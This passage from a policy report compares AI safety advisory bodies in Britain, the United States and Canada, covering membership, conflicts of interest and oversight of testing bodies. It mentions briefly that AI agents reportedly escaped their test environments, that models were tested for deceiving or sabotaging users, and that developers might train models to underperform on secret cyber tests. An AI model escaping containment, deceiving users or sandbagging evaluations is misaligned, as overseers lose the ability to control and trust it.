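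Kyle was right about the tests, though. The institute's first published results, from April 2024, covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, the strength of safeguards, and how well models act on their own, but not bias. This suggests that the government gave up a plan more than an established line of work. A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* objected that the government had committed itself to tackling a range of harms through the institute and now had no clear plan for them.

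The institute kept some of its social research, including work on how AI could influence people, and in 2025 it published research showing that chatbots can shift political opinions. It also kept its work on loss of control. Kyle told Parliament and the committee chair that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and he cited the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led.

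That citation is the closest any of the three documents comes to mentioning the advisory board. Kyle did not claim that the board's members had asked for the new name or that he had consulted them.

### Changes at the top

The leadership is better documented than the board. Oliver Ilott, the founding director, had worked on Brexit and Covid strategy and then led the domestic affairs team in the Prime Minister's private office, according to the UK government's page *Ollie Ilott*. In August 2025 the department promoted him to run all of its AI work.

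Adam Beaumont, GCHQ's chief AI officer, took over as interim director that autumn. In *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, Transformer wrote that the appointment appeared to cement the focus on national security. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, called it a step away from safety. Such readings were natural eight months after the renaming, but Beaumont had also led an AI research lab, according to the UK government's *Adam Beaumont*, and the job was temporary. By August 2026 he was returning to GCHQ.

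His successor, Henry de Zoete, was a special adviser in the Department for Education, co-founded a company that switched households to cheaper energy deals, and advised Rishi Sunak on AI while the institute was being set up. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* reported his appointment and that of the chief strategy officer, Nate Burnikell, who had been a civil servant for about ten years.

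The job advert *Director AISI* suggests that the AI Security Institute did not turn away from security in 2026. It says that the director and the chief research officer lead about 200 staff as equals. The chief research officer is in charge of the science, while the director handles policy, operations and relations with the national security community. Candidates for director needed to understand AI and its security risks or show that they could learn quickly, but they did not need a career in either field, so a director's CV is a weak guide to what the researchers are testing.

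De Zoete's investments also raise a potential conflict of interest, as Hogarth's did in 2023. De Zoete has invested in more than a hundred start-ups, according to the UK government's *Henry De Zoete*, which does not name them. Hogarth, who was still chair in May 2026, had sold his Anthropic shares. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion, according to the New York Times.

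Jade Leung, who had led the governance team at OpenAI, joined the institute in October 2023 and became its chief technology officer the following spring. From August 2025 she split her time between that job and advising the Prime Minister on AI. She left both posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She also became security adviser to the government's new AI Taskforce and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

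Her new title resembles Clifford's, but he was vice-chair of the advisory board and she is vice-chair of the institute. The Cabinet Office did not mention the board, so it is unclear whether she has taken over his role. The institute has kept an adviser who knows its work well, but she is less likely than a newcomer to question that work because she built much of it.

### The Alignment Project's advisers

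The institute has been far more open about a second group of advisers. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend. In the first round, more than 60 projects shared over £27 million, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. The fund's backers include the Canadian institute, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic.

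The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2025) named seven advisers, five of them with university posts:

- Yoshua Bengio, Université de Montréal
- Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University
- Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner at the University of California, Berkeley
- Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University
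- Marcelo Mattar, a psychologist and neuroscientist at New York University
- Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of Redwood Research, which studies risks from advanced AI
- Sydney Levine, a research scientist at Google DeepMind

There are no security officials, investors or doctors. Bengio is the only person known to have sat on both boards.

A fund like this needs advisers who can judge which lines of research are promising enough to deserve money. Goldwasser and Lincoln, for example, both favour work on "provable guarantees", meaning mathematical proof that a system will stay within certain limits. The head of an intelligence agency would be little help in judging such a proposal. Mattar argues that studying human thinking can guide the design of AI that people can trust. The AI Security Institute also expects progress to need fields from cognitive science to information theory, and it asks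 the advisers to guide the project's "direction and research focus".

A body that handles security risks also needs advisers with clearance, who can help persuade secretive agencies to cooperate. By contrast, the fund's advisers can work largely in the open because academic grants mostly lead to published papers. Well-known advisers may also attract applicants.

The conflicts of interest also differ. Alignment is a small field, and its leading researchers are likely to know the applicants or work at the same universities. Neither the launch announcement nor the project's page about its advisers explains what an adviser does when a colleague applies. Levine's employer also builds frontier AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic help to pay for the fund. These ties are less worrying than they would be on the institute's main board, because the fund does not test any company's models, but the companies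 could still nudge it towards research that suits them. The advisers may have little left to guide, because applications have closed and the institute thinks it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

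## United States advisory bodies from 2024 to 2026

On 26 April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) announced an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board. Its 22 members included the heads of four companies that build frontier AI: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, which owns Google. Less than eight months earlier, the British government had kept such companies off its own 2023 board.

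The board advised the Secretary of Homeland Security, Alejandro Mayorkas, on the use of AI in critical infrastructure, which covers sixteen sectors including energy, transport and agriculture. It did not advise the US testing centre, which belonged to a different department. It was similar to the British board in name and date, but less so in role.

### The secretary's board

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas to set up the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board and to include AI experts from companies, universities and government. Mayorkas created the board under the Homeland Security Act of 2002, which let him exempt it from the Federal Advisory Committee Act. He exempted it because of the "sensitive nature" of the subject, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Establishment of the Artificial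 Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024). The exemption freed the board from rules on balanced membership and open meetings, but the department still promised a balanced membership.

Mayorkas personally selected the members, as McKay reported in *DHS Establishes AI Safety and Security Board with Industry Leaders*, and the department stated in its notice that it was not asking for applications. The board could have up to 35 members, who served two-year terms that the secretary could renew twice or end early at any time. He also picked the vice-chair and, as non-voting chair, presided over the meetings at which members advised him.

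Every member joined as a representative, not as a temporary government employee, so none faced a conflict review. The board was therefore formally a stakeholder forum, even for members such as the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who might have expected to give independent advice. This arrangement also let company chiefs such as Anthropic's Amodei join without selling any shares, whereas Ian Hogarth had to sell his Anthropic shares to chair the British Taskforce.

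The US government published all of these terms in the Federal Register, its official journal, before the board first met. Britain has never published equivalent terms for its own board.

### Thirteen chief executives

*New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public/private sectors* (SecurityInfoWatch, 2024) reproduces the Department of Homeland Security's press release, which lists all the board's members and their posts.

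| Type of member | Number | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of technology companies | 10 | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Arvind Krishna (IBM), Satya Nadella (Microsoft), Shantanu Narayen (Adobe), Sundar Pichai (Alphabet), Chuck Robbins (Cisco), Adam Selipsky (Amazon Web Services), Lisa Su (AMD) |
| Heads of other companies | 3 | Ed Bastian (Delta Air Lines), Vicki Hollub (Occidental Petroleum), Kathy Warden (Northrop Grumman) |
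| Public officials | 3 | Bruce Harrell (mayor of Seattle), Wes Moore (governor of Maryland), Arati Prabhakar (White House science adviser) |
| Civil rights and other civil society leaders | 4 | Rumman Chowdhury (Humane Intelligence), Alexandra Reeve Givens (Center for Democracy and Technology), Damon Hewitt (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law), Maya Wiley (Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights) |
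| Academics and think tank researchers | 2 | Fei-Fei Li (Stanford University), Nicol Turner Lee (Brookings Institution) |

Some of these members would change category if the table were based on earlier careers. Amodei was an AI researcher before he ran a company. Li had been a chief scientist at Google Cloud, and Prabhakar had been a venture capital investor and the head of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Chowdhury could count as a technical expert, since her organisation tests AI systems. However the members are classified, company chiefs hold a majority of the seats.

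The board had no serving intelligence or defence official, while Britain's had three. One likely reason is that the two hosts needed different kinds of outside help. The British Taskforce sat in a science department and needed help from the security agencies. Homeland Security already had security staff, including its own cyber defence agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), but it did not build or sell AI.

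The small number of members who ran infrastructure is harder to explain. The board was to advise transport companies, internet providers and the operators of pipelines and power grids on using AI safely, and to help them prepare for disruptions that AI might cause. Delta and Occidental clearly ran infrastructure, and Cisco and Amazon's cloud division arguably did, but no member was the chief executive of a bank, a hospital or an electricity company. The board had far more suppliers of AI than infrastructure companies that would have to rely on it.

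SecurityWeek's *Tech CEOs Altman, Nadella, Pichai and Others Join Government AI Safety Board* noted that Meta and X had no seats on the board, although Meta also built large AI models.

### Companies advising on their own oversight

Within days, some experts objected that the line-up created conflicts of interest, according to Medial's *Critics question tech-heavy lineup of new Homeland Security AI safety board*. The companies on the board sold the technology whose risks it was supposed to reduce, so they had a reason to prefer mild recommendations. Federal News Network's *DHS fills out AI safety board with big tech execs* noted that the four largest AI developers had set up their own standards group, the Frontier Model Forum, the previous summer. Their chief executives would now advise the government on much the same subject.

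Another complaint was that "AI" covers so many technologies that the members might not agree on what they were protecting people from. That could well happen on a board that includes an oil company, a civil rights group and a chip designer.

When Mayorkas announced the board, he told reporters that it was "very important" to include the main developers and that the board would work on practical solutions, not theory, as Shepardson reported in *US Homeland Security names AI safety, security advisory board*. This is a good reason to listen to the developers, who knew their models best, but a weaker reason to give company chiefs 13 of the 22 seats. The department could have called them as witnesses and let other people write the advice.

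In April, the critics' case was also weaker than it sounds, because the department did not regulate AI models and the board could only advise. The case became stronger in November, when the board helped write guidelines on how AI developers should behave.

### The framework of November 2024

The board's main product was the *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*. The department wrote it in response to the board's finding that everyone involved needed clearer guidance, according to the Homeland Security Digital Library's *Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*. The voluntary framework divides responsibilities among five groups: cloud and computing providers, AI developers, infrastructure owners and operators, civil society, and public bodies. It covers model design, data handling and the monitoring of running systems.

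Mayorkas told reporters that industry had been "intensely engaged" in the work and had helped keep the guidelines practical. He said that all 23 members supported them, according to Federal News Network's *DHS unveils 'practical' AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure*. The department had announced 22 members in April, and the extra member may have been Mayorkas himself.

Unanimous support from such a mixed group could mean that the members agreed on the substance, or that the text committed them to little. A chief executive can easily endorse a voluntary guideline. The civil rights leaders also endorsed the text, and some passages look like their work, such as the advice that public bodies should not fund discriminatory technologies. Without minutes or recorded votes, outsiders can't tell who asked for what or who compromised.

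Professors could recommend a guideline, but chief executives such as Microsoft's Nadella could order their companies to follow it. Mayorkas was counting on this, and said he expected the members to adopt the framework in their own organisations and persuade others to do the same.

### How the board ended

Mayorkas said in November 2024 that he hoped the board would survive the change of president. On 20 January 2025, the new administration's first day, acting secretary Benjamine Huffman dismissed the members of every Homeland Security advisory committee, including the board. In his memo, Huffman wrote of "eliminating the misuse of resources" and invited the dismissed members to apply again, according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. A department spokesperson said that the department would no longer tolerate committees that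 undermined the president's agenda.

The public argument that followed was mostly about another group, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was investigating Chinese intrusions into American telecommunications networks. Kowatek's *Trump admin fires security board investigating Chinese hack of large ISPs* lists the AI board among the others affected. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, feared that Trump would fill the cyber board with loyalists. The committee's Republican chairman, Mark Green, replied that new leaders should be able to decide the future of a board their predecessors appointed. Brian Harrell, a former Homeland Security official, argued that most committees are political and that the administration needed people who shared its outlook.

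In a letter of 29 January, posted on the website of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025), one senator accepted that every president has a right to his own advisers, but called it "brash and shortsighted" to dismiss the old ones before any replacements were ready. This distinction is fair, because replacing political appointees after an election is normal, but a committee without members cannot give advice.

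The Department of Homeland Security never refilled the AI board. It abolished the board and seven other committees, effective 7 March 2025, saying this was in the department's best interest. Its *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) cites an executive order on shrinking the federal bureaucracy and gives no reason specific to AI, so the termination is poor evidence of what the new administration thought of the board's advice.

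The board had existed for less than eleven months when Huffman dismissed its members. Its formal documents were better than those of Britain's board, but they let any secretary dismiss the members at will. Congress could have protected the board by requiring it in law, as it had done for an advisory board on school safety. Huffman dismissed that board's members too, but the department was still legally required to have one.

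### The consortium around the testing centre

In 2023 NIST, the US testing centre's parent agency, announced a much larger group of outsiders, the AI Safety Institute Consortium. It brought together more than 280 organisations to work on guidelines and standards for measuring AI. Members include state and local governments, non-profits, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members*.

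Unlike the Homeland Security board, the consortium is made up of organisations that apply to join. Each applicant sends a letter of interest explaining what it can contribute, such as expertise, products, data or models. NIST accepts those with relevant technical abilities on a first-come, first-served basis and signs a research agreement with each.

The consortium's members mainly do technical work together, and giving advice is secondary. Of the six task groups that NIST set out in May 2026, one writes early drafts of testing standards and another looks for gaps in the science of evaluating AI. A third revives an earlier group on chemical and biological security. Biology was the obvious gap in Britain's 2023 board, and a consortium can easily fill such a gap by adding another group.

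Companies also have a conflict of interest here, since OpenAI and Google are helping to develop the methods others will use to measure their products. The risk is probably smaller than on a board of chief executives, because the consortium has hundreds of other members and the work is technical enough for an outside specialist to check once it is published. But a consortium this large can't do what a small board can, such as telling the head of the testing centre in private that the centre's priorities are wrong.

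NIST also decides the consortium's purpose. In May 2026 it renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and told it to concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, including the use of American AI. Existing members did not have to reapply, but to stay they had to sign an amendment accepting the changes, even if they had joined mainly to work on safety.

### Who oversees the testing centre

It is unclear whether the testing centre has its own external advisory board. News reports describe only officials as overseeing it in 2026, and the oversight arrangements changed several times that year.

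The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). In April 2026 the government hired a director and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST has also served as acting director. OpenAI was among those asking for the centre to get more money and support, which is unusual for a company whose products it tests.

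The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. NIST still publishes some related work, such as its draft guidance on biological uplift, but that guidance explains how to run tests and does not include results for particular models. ABC News compared this with car safety, where the government crash-tests cars and publishes the results.

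The White House meanwhile took more control of the centre. In the spring, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help run it. They were Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information, the administration was planning in October to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to work under Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

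Critics worry that political appointees could tone down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make these decisions. Supporters think a centre closer to the president would matter more and might get more money. This is plausible because the centre has such a small budget and no permanent head.

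Both sides could be right, because influence and independence are different things. The halt in publishing makes the critics' worry more serious, since outsiders can't check whether anyone has altered findings they aren't allowed to see. An external board with security clearance could do some of that checking, and moving staff closer to the White House is no substitute for it.

### The Super Intelligence Force

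On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a group he calls the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. He named four officials to lead it.

| Member | Post in October 2026 | Earlier career |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of National Intelligence | Corporate lawyer, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, federal prosecutor |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Lawyer, Senate aide, solicitor general of Virginia |
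| Emil Michael | Chief technology officer at the Pentagon | Senior executive at Uber, investor in technology companies |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz |

The four hold posts in intelligence, consumer protection and competition, military technology, and the federal workforce, and none came from AI research. Kupor seems the least obvious choice, because his office deals with hiring and managing civil servants. His earlier career at Andreessen Horowitz, a large investor in AI start-ups, may explain his inclusion better than his post does. Like Alex van Someren on the British board, he has a venture capital background that his job title doesn't show.

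*Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would also take part.

The Force is a committee of officials. All its known members already worked for the administration, and the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It is supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure companies and AI companies, but none of them has a seat. Britain's board also included officials, but they sat beside two AI researchers and a GP, and they advised a body that someone else ran. The Force's members are there to coordinate policy for which they are partly responsible.

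At first, the Super Intelligence Force had no budget, legal authority or place in the structure of government, according to Stan (2026) in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. By November, the White House was saying that Trump had formally established it. Its members could have influence without new powers because between them they already ran a consumer regulator and much of the government's intelligence and military research.

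Ferguson's role on the Force conflicts with his role at the FTC. The FTC was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had escaped from their test environments, and the Force also deals with both companies. Ferguson therefore needs the cooperation of companies that he may have to take to court. Selling shares would not solve this, because the conflict is between two public duties.

The group's tasks include implementing a safety accord that AI developers had signed at the White House the week before. Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk signed it, while Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but declined to sign. The one-page accord has no penalties or timetable, and the administration has not explained how it will check whether the companies comply.

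According to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, Clayton may also allow the industry to set up its own organisation for safety and security standards. He would know the model from his time as chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises the stockbrokers' self-regulatory organisation. A similar organisation for AI would give companies more influence than they ever had on the Homeland Security board, because they would write standards rather than only recommend them. Much would then depend on the supervisor. The Force, unlike the commission, has neither a large staff nor legal powers over such an organisation.

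### The President's Council

Trump also commissioned the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to report on the risks, the White House told the Associated Press in November 2026. The council advises the president on science and technology in general. Under the January 2025 order that set up its current version, most members come from outside the federal government, so it is closer to an external board than the Force is.

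Trump appointed the council's first members on 25 March 2026, according to the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026). He chose them to cover all of science and technology, six months before the companies signed the safety accord and he named the Force, so the council's membership is weak evidence of what he wants the report to find.

The council also partly overlaps with the people running AI policy. Kratsios, the president's science adviser, is one of its chairs and was due to oversee the officials moving from the testing centre. He would therefore help to lead an outside review of risks that his own staff were responsible for measuring. The report would still have some value because the other members could disagree with him, but they would have more freedom to criticise the government's testing if someone else took his place as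 chair.

### Executive Order 14409

An intelligence agency may now make the most important decisions about AI testing in the United States. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which set up a voluntary system for assessing how well new models can carry out cyberattacks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how the system works.

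A small group of national security officials develops a classified set of tests and a threshold. A model that meets the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". If the developer has agreed to take part, the government then asks for access to the model for up to 30 days. After that, the developer can release the model to "trusted partners", companies that get early access so they can protect critical infrastructure.

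Under the American order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals intelligence agency, sets the standard and makes the final decision on whether a model meets it. Britain gave the equivalent official, the head of GCHQ, a seat on an advisory board.

There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. A public test of hacking ability could help attackers, and developers could train their models to score below a threshold they knew. But secrecy also means that few people can notice a mistake. If the NSA sets the threshold too high, a dangerous model could reach the market without the extra scrutiny, and if it sets the threshold too low, harmless models will be delayed. The Federation of American Scientists argues that nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the access to catch such errors.

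Other critics doubt that the system does much at all. Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026) reported their warning that the order offered "performative" reassurance and would change little about how and when companies release models. It also pointed to deep staff cuts in the government's security teams. The critics' concern is separate from the NSA's double role, and an outside check would not resolve it, because an assessor can find errors in a voluntary test but can't make a developer take part.

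### The proposal for outside assessors

To separate the two roles, the federation wants the Pentagon to appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These research institutions depend on federal money but are run by contractors, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) explains. They exist to do work that neither the government nor private companies can do well alone, and they can often recruit specialists whom agencies struggle to hire.

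The federation suggests four candidates: MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. All four have worked on AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on funding from the developers whose models they would assess. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. The government already uses a similar arrangement for cloud computing, where outside assessors check a service's security before agencies authorise it.

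The assessors would have full-time staff and secure buildings, and they would examine the evidence behind particular decisions, whereas an advisory board's members meet every few weeks or months and discuss what officials choose to show them. The assessors would be much better than a board at finding a flaw in a test, but would have less reason to ask whether cyberattacks were the right thing to test for.

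The federation admits that another layer of assessment would take time and resources, but thinks this is manageable because the centres already have Pentagon contracts, staff and facilities. Time may be the harder problem, because assessors who had to finish within the same 30 days as the government's own testers could end up spending more effort on the paperwork than on the model.

The centres' independence also has a limit, which the proposal plays down. They are independent of the AI companies, but they have long-term relationships with the agencies that fund them. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors. The federation counts the centres' existing ties to the agencies as an advantage, and those ties do help with access to secret material. But a centre that gets most of its income from the Defense Department may hesitate to tell one of the department's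 agencies that its threshold is wrong. Having another department choose the assessors, or letting them report to Congress as well, would reduce that pressure.

The federation's second proposal is for NIST to publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners, based on what a company does, after consulting the heads of the NSA and CISA. The order gives no public criteria, so a company that fails to get early access cannot know why. Publishing them would be cheaper than appointing assessors and would reveal nothing about the secret tests. But it would give more work to NIST, whose head was already standing in as director of the testing centre.

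## Canada's advisory group of researchers

Canada has an outside group to advise its AI safety institute on priorities, something the US testing centre seems to lack. François-Philippe Champagne, then the innovation minister, announced the Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group on 6 March 2025, four months after the government founded the institute. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada moves toward safe and responsible artificial intelligence* (2025), the group would give "technical advice" on the risks of AI systems and help the institute choose its research.

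On the same day, Champagne added more business executives to the Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence, which dates from 2019. The safety group, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, is formally attached to that council.

### The ten members

| Member | Public or non-profit post at appointment | Work for companies |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Professor, Université de Montréal; scientific director, Mila | None listed |
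| Jeff Clune | Professor, University of British Columbia | DeepMind (adviser at appointment); earlier OpenAI and Uber |
| David Duvenaud | Associate professor, University of Toronto | Earlier Anthropic; has advised Cohere |
| Golnoosh Farnadi | Assistant professor, McGill University | Google (visiting researcher at appointment) |
| David Lie | Professor, University of Toronto | None listed |
| Deval Pandya | Head of AI engineering, Vector Institute | Earlier Shell |
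| Joelle Pineau | Professor, McGill University | Meta (head of AI research at appointment) |
| Deborah Raji | Fellow, Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights | None listed |
| Elissa Strome | Head of the national AI research strategy, CIFAR | None listed |
| Adam White | Assistant professor, University of Alberta; scientific director, Amii | RL Core Technologies (co-founder); earlier DeepMind |

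Mila, the Vector Institute and Amii are Canada's three national AI institutes, in Montreal, Toronto and Edmonton.

Seven members are professors, two manage research organisations, and Raji works for a civil rights group. The group looks even more uniform by career than by current job, because Raji is an AI researcher too. The main exceptions are Lie, who works on computer security, and Strome, who trained as a neuroscientist and then moved into research management.

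No member was a serving security official or a practising doctor, and no member's biography includes work on biological weapons. That gap matters less than it did on the British board, because the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute puts less emphasis on those weapons. The risks listed on its page are fraud and impersonation using fake content, and systems that are dangerous or escape human oversight.

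The group covers bias in AI. Farnadi runs a lab on fairness in algorithms, and Raji studies how the design of AI models affects discrimination and consumer protection. Champagne announced their appointment three weeks after the British government said its own institute would not focus on bias.

### Ties to AI companies

Half of the members have worked for or with Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta or Google (which owns DeepMind), and three still did when they joined. Nobody on Britain's 2023 board worked for such a company at the time, though Paul Christiano had earlier led a team at OpenAI. Such ties bring useful knowledge. For example, Duvenaud led a team at Anthropic that tested whether models would deceive or sabotage their users (Hemmadi, 2025, *Ottawa shakes up AI advisory group with star researchers and big companies*). A new institute needs to learn how to run tests like that, and few people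 outside the companies have done so.

In June 2026 the government's page still described Pineau as Meta's vice-president for AI research. She had left in May 2025 and joined Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, as chief AI officer that August, according to Hemmadi (2025). The move made her conflict of interest more immediate, because she helps advise the Canadian institute on its priorities while leading research at one of its partners. The institute and Cohere have signed a memorandum to work together on safety research and testing, according to the *Question Period Note* (2025) from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the department that houses the institute.

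Bengio's biography on the official page omits LawZero, his organisation for developing safer AI, although the February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which he chaired, lists it among his affiliations (Bengio, 2026). LawZero has $300 million in backing from Canada and Germany, according to *Federal government launches new national AI council* (Nichols, 2026). The chair of the safety group therefore runs research that the same government helps to fund, though he may well be the best person for both jobs.

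### Ties to the institute's money

The members' links to CIFAR, the research organisation through which the institute funds outside experts, may matter more than their company ties but have attracted less attention. The government gave CIFAR $27 million to run the institute's independent research programme, out of an initial budget of $50 million over five years. Strome is a senior executive at CIFAR, and six of the other nine members hold research chairs that carry its name. When the group advises the institute on research priorities, it is advising on a budget that may benefit its members' employers and colleagues.

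This would be hard to avoid entirely, because Canada has few leading AI safety researchers and CIFAR supports many of them. But a few members from other countries or fields would have reduced the problem.

### Industry, civil society and academia

The terms of reference call for leading experts "in Canada" from a range of regions, including members from Canadian industry, civil society and academia. Most members came from academia. Pineau was the clearest industry member at appointment, though her company was American. White had co-founded a start-up that applies AI to industrial control, including water treatment, but he was mainly a professor. Raji was the only member whose main post was in civil society, at an American organisation, and she was also finishing a doctorate in California.

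The regional spread is a little better. The other nine members worked in Ontario, Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia, where the three national institutes and most of the country's AI research are based.

Champagne had put Canadian industry on the other body, the refreshed Advisory Council, which included executives from Cohere, the retailer Canadian Tire, the consulting firm CGI and AltaML, an AI company in Edmonton. Hemmadi thought the split between a research group and an industry group reflected two government priorities, building public trust in AI and getting businesses to use it. Start-up leaders had complained that the government worried too much about risk, while some researchers thought companies were ignoring safety in pursuit of profit.

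The two camps also wanted different things from the safety group. Nicole Janssen, AltaML's co-chief executive and a member of the Advisory Council, hoped it would show how to deal with AI's risks without stirring up new fears. Duvenaud thought some alarm was justified. He said researchers were trying to build machines that exceed human abilities, and "no one actually has a good plan" for what happens if they succeed.

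### The terms of reference

Under the Government of Canada's rules, the minister appoints individual members for two years and can renew their appointments for two more. The first terms should run out in early 2027. Individual members are unpaid and may not represent their employers. Ex officio members may present their organisation's opinion but may not use their seat to benefit it.

The published list does not show which members are ex officio. CIFAR and each of the three national institutes have a senior person in the group, so these look like institutional seats, but this is a guess. If they are, Strome, for instance, could speak for CIFAR in a meeting, and her successor at CIFAR would inherit the seat.

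All members must avoid real, potential and apparent conflicts of interest, but unlike Britain's code for scientific committees, the terms do not call for published declarations of interests.

ISED can invite officials from other departments or outside specialists to the group's regular video meetings for particular items, so the group could hear from an intelligence officer or a virologist who isn't a member. But guests mostly answer the question on the agenda, whereas members are also present when the group decides what to ask next.

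Both the group and the department must approve any report before it is published. This prevents officials from publishing something in the members' name without their consent, which is a real risk because the department may write the first draft. It also lets the department block a warning that the group wants to publish.

Members can still speak as individuals. Duvenaud did so when he told a parliamentary committee that Canada should build a coalition of middle powers large enough for the United States and China to take seriously (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #27 for Industry and Technology*). His testimony therefore doesn't show what the group has advised.

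### What the group has done

There is almost no public record of the group's work. Its terms say only that summaries of its meetings "could be published", and its web page had none as of June 2026. The minutes, which should record recusals, are not there either, so outsiders cannot check whether Pineau recuses herself when the institute's work with Cohere comes up.

ISED's 2025 briefing note on the institute describes its funding, partners and research priorities but does not mention the group. The note was written to help a minister answer questions in Parliament, which did not require listing every adviser, so the omission is weak evidence that the group has had little influence. The government still counts the group as active. When ISED launched a new council in October 2026, it said the council would build on the group's work and not replace it.

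The older Advisory Council has been somewhat more open than the safety group. ISED's *Meeting summaries* cover its meetings from late 2021, but the two most recent are from November 2023 and June 2025, 19 months apart. According to the 2023 summary, members called for more investment in AI safety research, better evaluations of AI systems, and the use of existing organisations to do the research. A year later the government founded an institute that works largely through existing organisations. Officials may already have been planning this, so the summary doesn't prove that the council's advice led to it. But outsiders can at least compare the members' advice with what the government did, which they can't do for the safety group.

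### CIFAR's research council

A month before the safety group, CIFAR created a research council to advise it on running the institute's research programme. Brooks (2025), in *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR announces council membership*, lists two co-directors and nine other members. Most are AI researchers or managers at the national institutes, but their backgrounds are more varied than those of the safety group's members. Catherine Régis, one of the co-directors, is a professor of health law. Geoffrey Rockwell works on the ethics of technology and teaches in a philosophy department, and Joel Martin is the chief science officer of the National Research Council, the government's research agency.

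This council's work is easier to see because grants are public. In 2025 the programme spent $2.4 million on 12 projects, according to *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026). One builds a system to help civil society groups detect disinformation campaigns. Another looks at the risks companion chatbots pose to vulnerable people, and a third tested the reliability of 11 leading AI models. The programme also funds work on AI-generated evidence in court and on models that handle some dialects worse than others.

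These projects suit a council with lawyers and social researchers, and have little to do with the hacking and biological threats that British ministers emphasised. The grants are evidence of the programme's priorities, but they don't show whether the council pushed for these subjects or only approved them.

Pandya and Strome sit on both the research council and the safety group. Strome also sits on the Advisory Council and on a separate Health Canada committee that advises on AI in health. This overlap helps the bodies keep track of one another, but it relies heavily on one busy person.

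### The strategy task force

In September 2025 Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, set up a third kind of group, the AI Strategy Task Force, and gave it 30 days to help rewrite the national AI strategy. According to BetaKit's *Minister Evan Solomon reveals Canada's AI Task Force*, he said government too often suffered from "committee-itis".

The task force started with 26 members, each assigned to one of eight themes. Ten worked on adoption, commercialisation, and helping companies grow, the three themes closest to business. They included Patrick Pichette, a partner at the venture capital firm Inovia, and the heads of several technology companies. Three members worked on safety and public trust, including Pineau, who was by then at Cohere.

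Another three members covered security, including Shelly Bruce, a former head of the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's counterpart to GCHQ. However, the group was temporary and advised on economic strategy as much as on risk. David Naylor, the only professor of medicine, covered education and skills.

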